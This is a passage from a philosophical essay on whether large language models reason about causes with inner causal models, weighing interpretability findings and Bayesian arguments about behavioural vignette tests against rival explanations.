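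Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on some of these sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began getting nearly all the new sums right too. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles, so that large sums wrapped around the circle. Memorised answers would have given it a perfect score in training, but the training also penalised large weights, which favoured a more compact method.

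Goldstein and Levinstein give a reason to expect something similar in language models. A network that has to continue a physics textbook will predict the words better if it represents some physics, so training on words can favour representations of things other than words. They also cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on data from processes with hidden states. The activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given what the network had seen so far.

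All this supports the first premise well. But the conclusion concerns causal relations in one language model's answers to one set of stories. The findings support it only if they carry over from small networks to large ones, from states to causal relations, from other tasks to vignettes, and from what a network can do to what it does with a given prompt.

### From an Othello network to GPT-4

The clearest world models have been found in small networks that learned one narrow task, such as Othello, whereas GPT-4 is very large and learned from all kinds of writing. Outsiders can't examine GPT-4's activations, so anyone who applies the argument to it has to rely on findings about other networks.

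Even large language models evidently form internal states that stand for particular things and affect what the models write. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, to descriptions that don't name it, and to pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic amplified this direction, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

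But a large model may reach its answers in a messier way than a small one. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, others work out that it ends in 5 or in 95, and the combination gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms and consider them the norm in large language models. They note that even the Othello network seems to rely on many local rules.

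An answer about the Mar bite could likewise come from several mechanisms at once. One might combine the evidence as a collider structure implies, another might respond to the phrase "a further test", and a third might draw on similar puzzles in the training text. It would then be partly true that an inner causal model produced the answer. The extent could vary between vignettes, and we couldn't determine it from the answer alone.

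### From states to causal relations

Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar, which permits some moves and forbids others. They are not sure that a network that models such rules has causal models of physical processes.

Some of their other evidence has the same limitation. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2. A network with this information has something like an atlas and a timeline, neither of which includes causes. A timeline may show that a drought came before a famine, but not whether the famine would have happened without the drought.

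Language models can represent relations as well as locations and dates. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the network adds a list of numbers to its activations, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the network was processing "China", it produced "Beijing". The list therefore works like the relation "capital of", which applies to many countries, rather than like a single stored fact. However, the method was unreliable and had no effect in 37% of cases.

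Unlike "capital of", a causal relation has to yield different answers depending on whether someone observes the effect or produces it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte came nearest to showing this when they edited a single causal arrow, but their network had been trained only on data from structural causal models. None of the experiments that supporters of the argument cite includes a similar edit to a general-purpose language model answering a vignette.

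### From one task to another

A network's knowledge can generalise well within a single task. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on data that excluded all games beginning with a particular one of the four possible first moves. The network did just as well on those games as on the others.

Results are less consistent across tasks. For example, Vafa and colleagues' taxi network made legal turns without a coherent map. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention Cheryl's birthday, a puzzle in which people work out a date from what others know or don't know. GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed simple variants of it. Those models are now old, but GPT-4, whose answers the argument is supposed to reinterpret, is older.

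They also mention the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" fails on "B is A". A similar failure would matter a great deal for causal reasoning. Someone with a causal model of the island can predict a fever from a bite and infer a probable bite from a fever. A network that had stored only "Reb bites lead to fever" might make the prediction but fail at the inference. Good answers in one direction would then be poor evidence that the model could reason in the other.

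Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be "extremely complex and context-sensitive". That may be right, and it would explain why a model can succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. But it also weakens the reinterpretation argument. The more a network's representations depend on context, the less we can learn from a network playing Othello about how a different network handles a story involving mops.

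### From having a mechanism to using it

Even if a language model contains a general mechanism for causal reasoning, it might not use that mechanism to answer a particular vignette. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a mechanism that processes the logical form correctly but is outweighed by other mechanisms that respond to the content. The model was less likely to accept the conclusion that some apples are institutions than the conclusion that all apples are fruits, although both followed from their premises.

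Both kinds of mechanism favour the right answer to the sensible syllogism and to a vignette in which smoking causes cancer, so a right answer doesn't show which one the network used. Anti-commonsense items separate the two, but a network that fails them may either lack a causal mechanism or have one that something else overrides. Ding and Zhang's models may have had an overridden causal mechanism, though the format of the questions could also explain their wrong answers.

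In the modular addition experiment, Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the network at various points in its training. They found a period in which the network already had the circle method but still held its memorised answers. It got nearly all the new sums right only after it had discarded those answers. Someone who looked only at its answers to new sums during this period would have missed the circle method. Its answers to the training sums could also have misled a reader into crediting that method with answers the network had memorised.

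### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem can show how much each kind of evidence contributes. Let M be the hypothesis that an inner causal model produces a language model's answers, and let R be a rival explanation, such as a set of rules of thumb. For simplicity, assume that one of the two is true. After we see the answers A, the probability of M is

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / (P(M) × P(A | M) + P(R) × P(A | R)).

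P(M) is the prior, the probability we give to M before we see the answers. The figures in this table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones:

| Situation | Prior for M | Chance of these answers if M is true | Chance of these answers if R is true | Probability of M after the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vignette | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary vignette, after findings about other networks | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
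| Better vignette | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Better vignette, after findings about other networks | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Answers to an ordinary vignette are weak evidence for M because the rival explanation predicts them nearly as well. They raise the probability of M from 0.20 to 0.25. If findings about other networks first raise the prior to 0.50, the same answers raise the probability to 0.57. Most of the total increase then comes from the findings, and the vignette adds only 0.07.

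The ordinary vignette multiplies the odds of M by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, whatever the prior. Similarly, an outbreak makes measles more likely in the doctor's patient, but it doesn't make the rash more specific to measles. The findings about internals give us a reason to believe in inner causal models, but they leave the old vignette results as weak as they were, so it is misleading to call this "reinterpretation".

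A better vignette can multiply the odds that the network has a causal model by 8, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.67 without any evidence from interpretability. One such vignette would ask several questions that the rival can't answer with a single shortcut. If the rival gets each of four independent questions right 56% of the time, it gets all four right only 10% of the time. A network with a causal model would need to be about 95% accurate on each question to get all four right 80% of the time.

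Some networks that have a causal model may also fail a harder vignette. If their chance of passing it fell from 0.80 to 0.40, a pass would raise the probability of M to 0.50 instead of 0.67, still much more than the 0.25 from passing the ordinary vignette. With the figures in the table, failing the harder vignette is also more informative, since it lowers the probability of M from 0.20 to 0.05, while failing the ordinary one lowers it to 0.11.

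Musker and Pavlick's results suggest that overall agreement with people is an ordinary test in this sense, because GPT-3 did fairly well on it despite failing some of the causal comparisons. A stricter test might describe a land where an object works only if its maker intended it for that job. The maker's intention should then affect the answers even when the story specifies the object's structure and how someone uses it. If a network mainly associates cloth on a stick with mops, its answers probably wouldn't show this effect.

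#### How far the prior should rise

The prior of 0.50 is generous. Suppose the probability of M is 1 if the findings carry over completely and 0.20 otherwise. A prior of 0.50 then requires about a 38% chance that they carry over, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.50. The findings have four gaps to cross, so each crossing would need a probability of about 78%, given the ones before it. That seems high for the gap between states and causal relations, where the evidence is thinnest.

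Findings about internals can also change the other numbers, sometimes in ways that weaken the argument. If they show that collections of local rules imitate causal reasoning well, the rival's 0.60 should rise. If it rose to 0.75, the vignette result would raise even a prior of 0.50 only to 0.52. If they show that other mechanisms often override sound ones, the 0.80 should fall. If both numbers were 0.60, the vignette result would not change the prior at all.

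Looking inside the same language model as it answers the same vignette tests M directly. For example, a researcher could copy the causal structure of the twin story, in which the fever attracts the mosquitoes, into a run on the original Ling fever story. Suppose the answer changes as predicted with probability 0.70 if M is true and 0.05 if R is true. A successful test would then raise the probability of M from 0.25 to 0.82, a far larger increase than general findings about other networks could reasonably justify.

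### Why answers and mechanisms need separate tests

Yetman argues that neither performance nor competence determines the other, as the modular addition network illustrates. Models with different competences can perform the same, so benchmark scores alone can't establish what a language model represents.

Yetman defends explanations in terms of sub-personal representations, which belong to some part of a system's processing and needn't be beliefs of the whole system. For example, a person's visual system represents edges whether or not the person thinks about them. He considers such representations key to explaining robust, systematic and flexible performance, especially on tasks for which a model has received no worked examples. This view lends some support to the idea that some vignette answers come from an inner causal model. But Yetman wants the case to rest on an analysis of the particular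 behaviour, whereas much of the support for the reinterpretation argument comes from studies of other networks.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) similarly distinguishes conforming to a rule from having tacit knowledge of it. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils equally well. A picture of a dog with pointy ears would separate the two rules, just as a better vignette separates a causal model from a rival. Even then, the network would only conform to the remaining rule. Tacit knowledge, a notion Budding takes from the philosopher Martin Davies, requires the rule to describe a structure inside the network that guides its behaviour.

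Budding argues that some language models probably have tacit knowledge of certain facts. Meng and colleagues edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When asked about walking to the tower, the edited network mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. The edit had changed answers to related questions that the researchers hadn't targeted. A claim that a language model uses an inner causal model needs similar evidence, in which editing one causal arrow also changes answers to related questions that the edit didn't target.

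#### Interpretability needs behaviour too

Goldstein and Levinstein think that access to a network's internals partly makes up for limited behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that internal findings are hard to interpret without varied behavioural tests. Their draft paper is mainly about beliefs, desires and intentions, but its central example also applies to vignettes.

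Believing something means taking it as true across contexts and revising it in response to evidence. *Acceptance*, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating something as a basis for action in a particular context, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence. Friedman and Duede argue that it would be hard to tell belief from acceptance with a probe, because both affect what a system does and both can appear in many domains. To separate them, a researcher has to change the context and see whether the state persists.

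Some vignettes contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents cancer. A probe may find this relation in the network's activations, but that may not show whether the network applies it only within the story or mixes it with what it has learned about the world. A researcher could test this by asking about a smoker in the story and then about a real one. If the network answers that smoking lowers the first smoker's risk of cancer and raises the second's, it keeps the story's causal model separate from the one it learned in training.

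A probe's label can also be wrong in a way that behaviour would reveal. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for "true" might instead detect "widely believed", since the two coincide for most statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a classifier that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, and it failed on negated statements. A probe for "X causes Y" might likewise detect "people often mention X as a reason for Y". Researchers can tell which it detects only by including stories in which the two differ.

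Friedman and Duede draw their positive proposal from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to sense their surroundings, and researchers first studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. When the researchers watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals. Testing with narrow signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend similar attention to the variety of settings in which a language model operates, such as different prompts, tools and conversation lengths.

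Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A system would almost certainly fail a severe test of a hypothesis if the hypothesis were false. The small chance that it would pass anyway corresponds to the rival's 0.10 in the Bayesian table. They accept that such tests support only limited conclusions, because success in one context doesn't guarantee success in another.

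Friedman and Duede go too far, at least on the question of inner causal models, when they suggest that researchers can often set aside a model's internals. This is sensible for some practical purposes, such as checking whether a model's advice changes during a long conversation. But a look-up table could in principle pass any finite set of behavioural tests, so the claim that a model uses an inner causal model needs internal evidence, however severe the tests are. Their better point is that each kind of evidence helps to interpret the other. Behavioural tests identify which distinctions a network makes, and experiments on its activations can then show how it makes them.

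### How text could teach a network about causes

The reinterpretation argument is more plausible if a network can learn about causes from text. One possible explanation of how it could is variational induction, which the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch has developed from John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes. Variational induction infers causes from what changes when one circumstance changes and the others stay the same, rather than from how often two things occur together.

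If two houses differ only in that one has a blown fuse, and the lights are out only in that house, the fuse makes a difference. If they differ only in the colour of the front door and the lights are on in both, the colour makes no difference. With enough such comparisons, someone can identify the causes of a blackout without being told them.

Text contains many such contrasts. In stories, repair manuals and accident reports, a small change in the circumstances often leads to a different outcome. A network that predicts text well has to respond to the changes that affect what comes next and ignore those that don't. It could therefore learn which circumstances affect which outcomes, even when no sentence states the relation. This partly answers the conjecture by Zečević and colleagues that language models only repeat causal facts from their training text.

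However, variational induction needs the other relevant circumstances to stay the same, and writers leave most of them out and choose which to mention. People rarely mention a fuse unless something has gone wrong, so even the sentence "the fuse was fine" may make a blackout more likely in the rest of the story. A network could learn this pattern in how people write along with the one about electricity.

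Variational induction also leaves open how a network stores what it has learned. The network might build a causal graph, or it might learn thousands of separate rules about which changes matter in which kinds of story. Both would produce sound answers to many vignettes. Variational induction makes good answers more probable under either hypothesis, so it explains causal competence without favouring an inner causal model.

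### Whether the states represent the world

Even if a researcher found a causal graph inside a language model and showed that the model uses it, it would still be unclear whether the graph represents causes in the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the problem by imagining an octopus that listens to telegraph messages between two islands. It learns the patterns so well that it can take one person's place in the conversation. They argue that its messages about coconuts mean nothing to it, because it has never come across one.

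According to structural-correspondence accounts, an internal structure can represent something by mirroring its relations, as a street map mirrors a city. Williams stresses that such matches are easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but that wouldn't make the frog's brain a map of them. For representation, Williams also requires that the system's processing respond to the internal relations and that its success depend on how well those relations match the thing they represent.

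It is hard to show that a language model meets the second condition. In some models, for example, the activations for similar colours are close together. This arrangement may help the network because it matches the colours themselves, or because it matches how people use colour words, which reflects the colours. The same problem arises with causal models. An arrow from bites to fevers in a network's causal model might be useful because bites cause fevers, or because people write as if they do.

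Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then wrong if a language model's task is to answer factual questions, but right if its task is to predict what people write. A model's training could help determine which task it has. Next-word prediction rewards likely text, whereas later training on human ratings may reward true answers. Williams thinks it is a serious possibility that text-only models represent the world, but one that evidence has yet to settle.

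Teleosemantic theories make training central because they hold that what a state represents depends on what some process selected it to do. For example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, but evolution favoured this because those things were usually flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for these theories to apply, since it keeps the weights that reduce errors, and that it could select for tracking the world.

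*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges this. It concludes that the features of a network trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a more favourable view from Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think further training can give a language model the function of matching its outputs to the world. They suggest that even examples in a prompt might do this.

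The disagreement affects what a causal graph would represent, but not whether a network uses one. A network trained only on writing from before 1880, when many people blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, might contain an arrow from marsh air to malaria. That arrow could be accurate if it represents the statistics of the text or the beliefs of the writers, but it is wrong if it represents the causes of malaria. Whichever it represents, removing it should change the same answers. In the story about Reb and Mar mosquitoes, which don't exist, there are no real bites or fevers for the arrows to match. A researcher can therefore test whether a language model uses the collider in the story without first deciding whether the collider represents anything outside the text.
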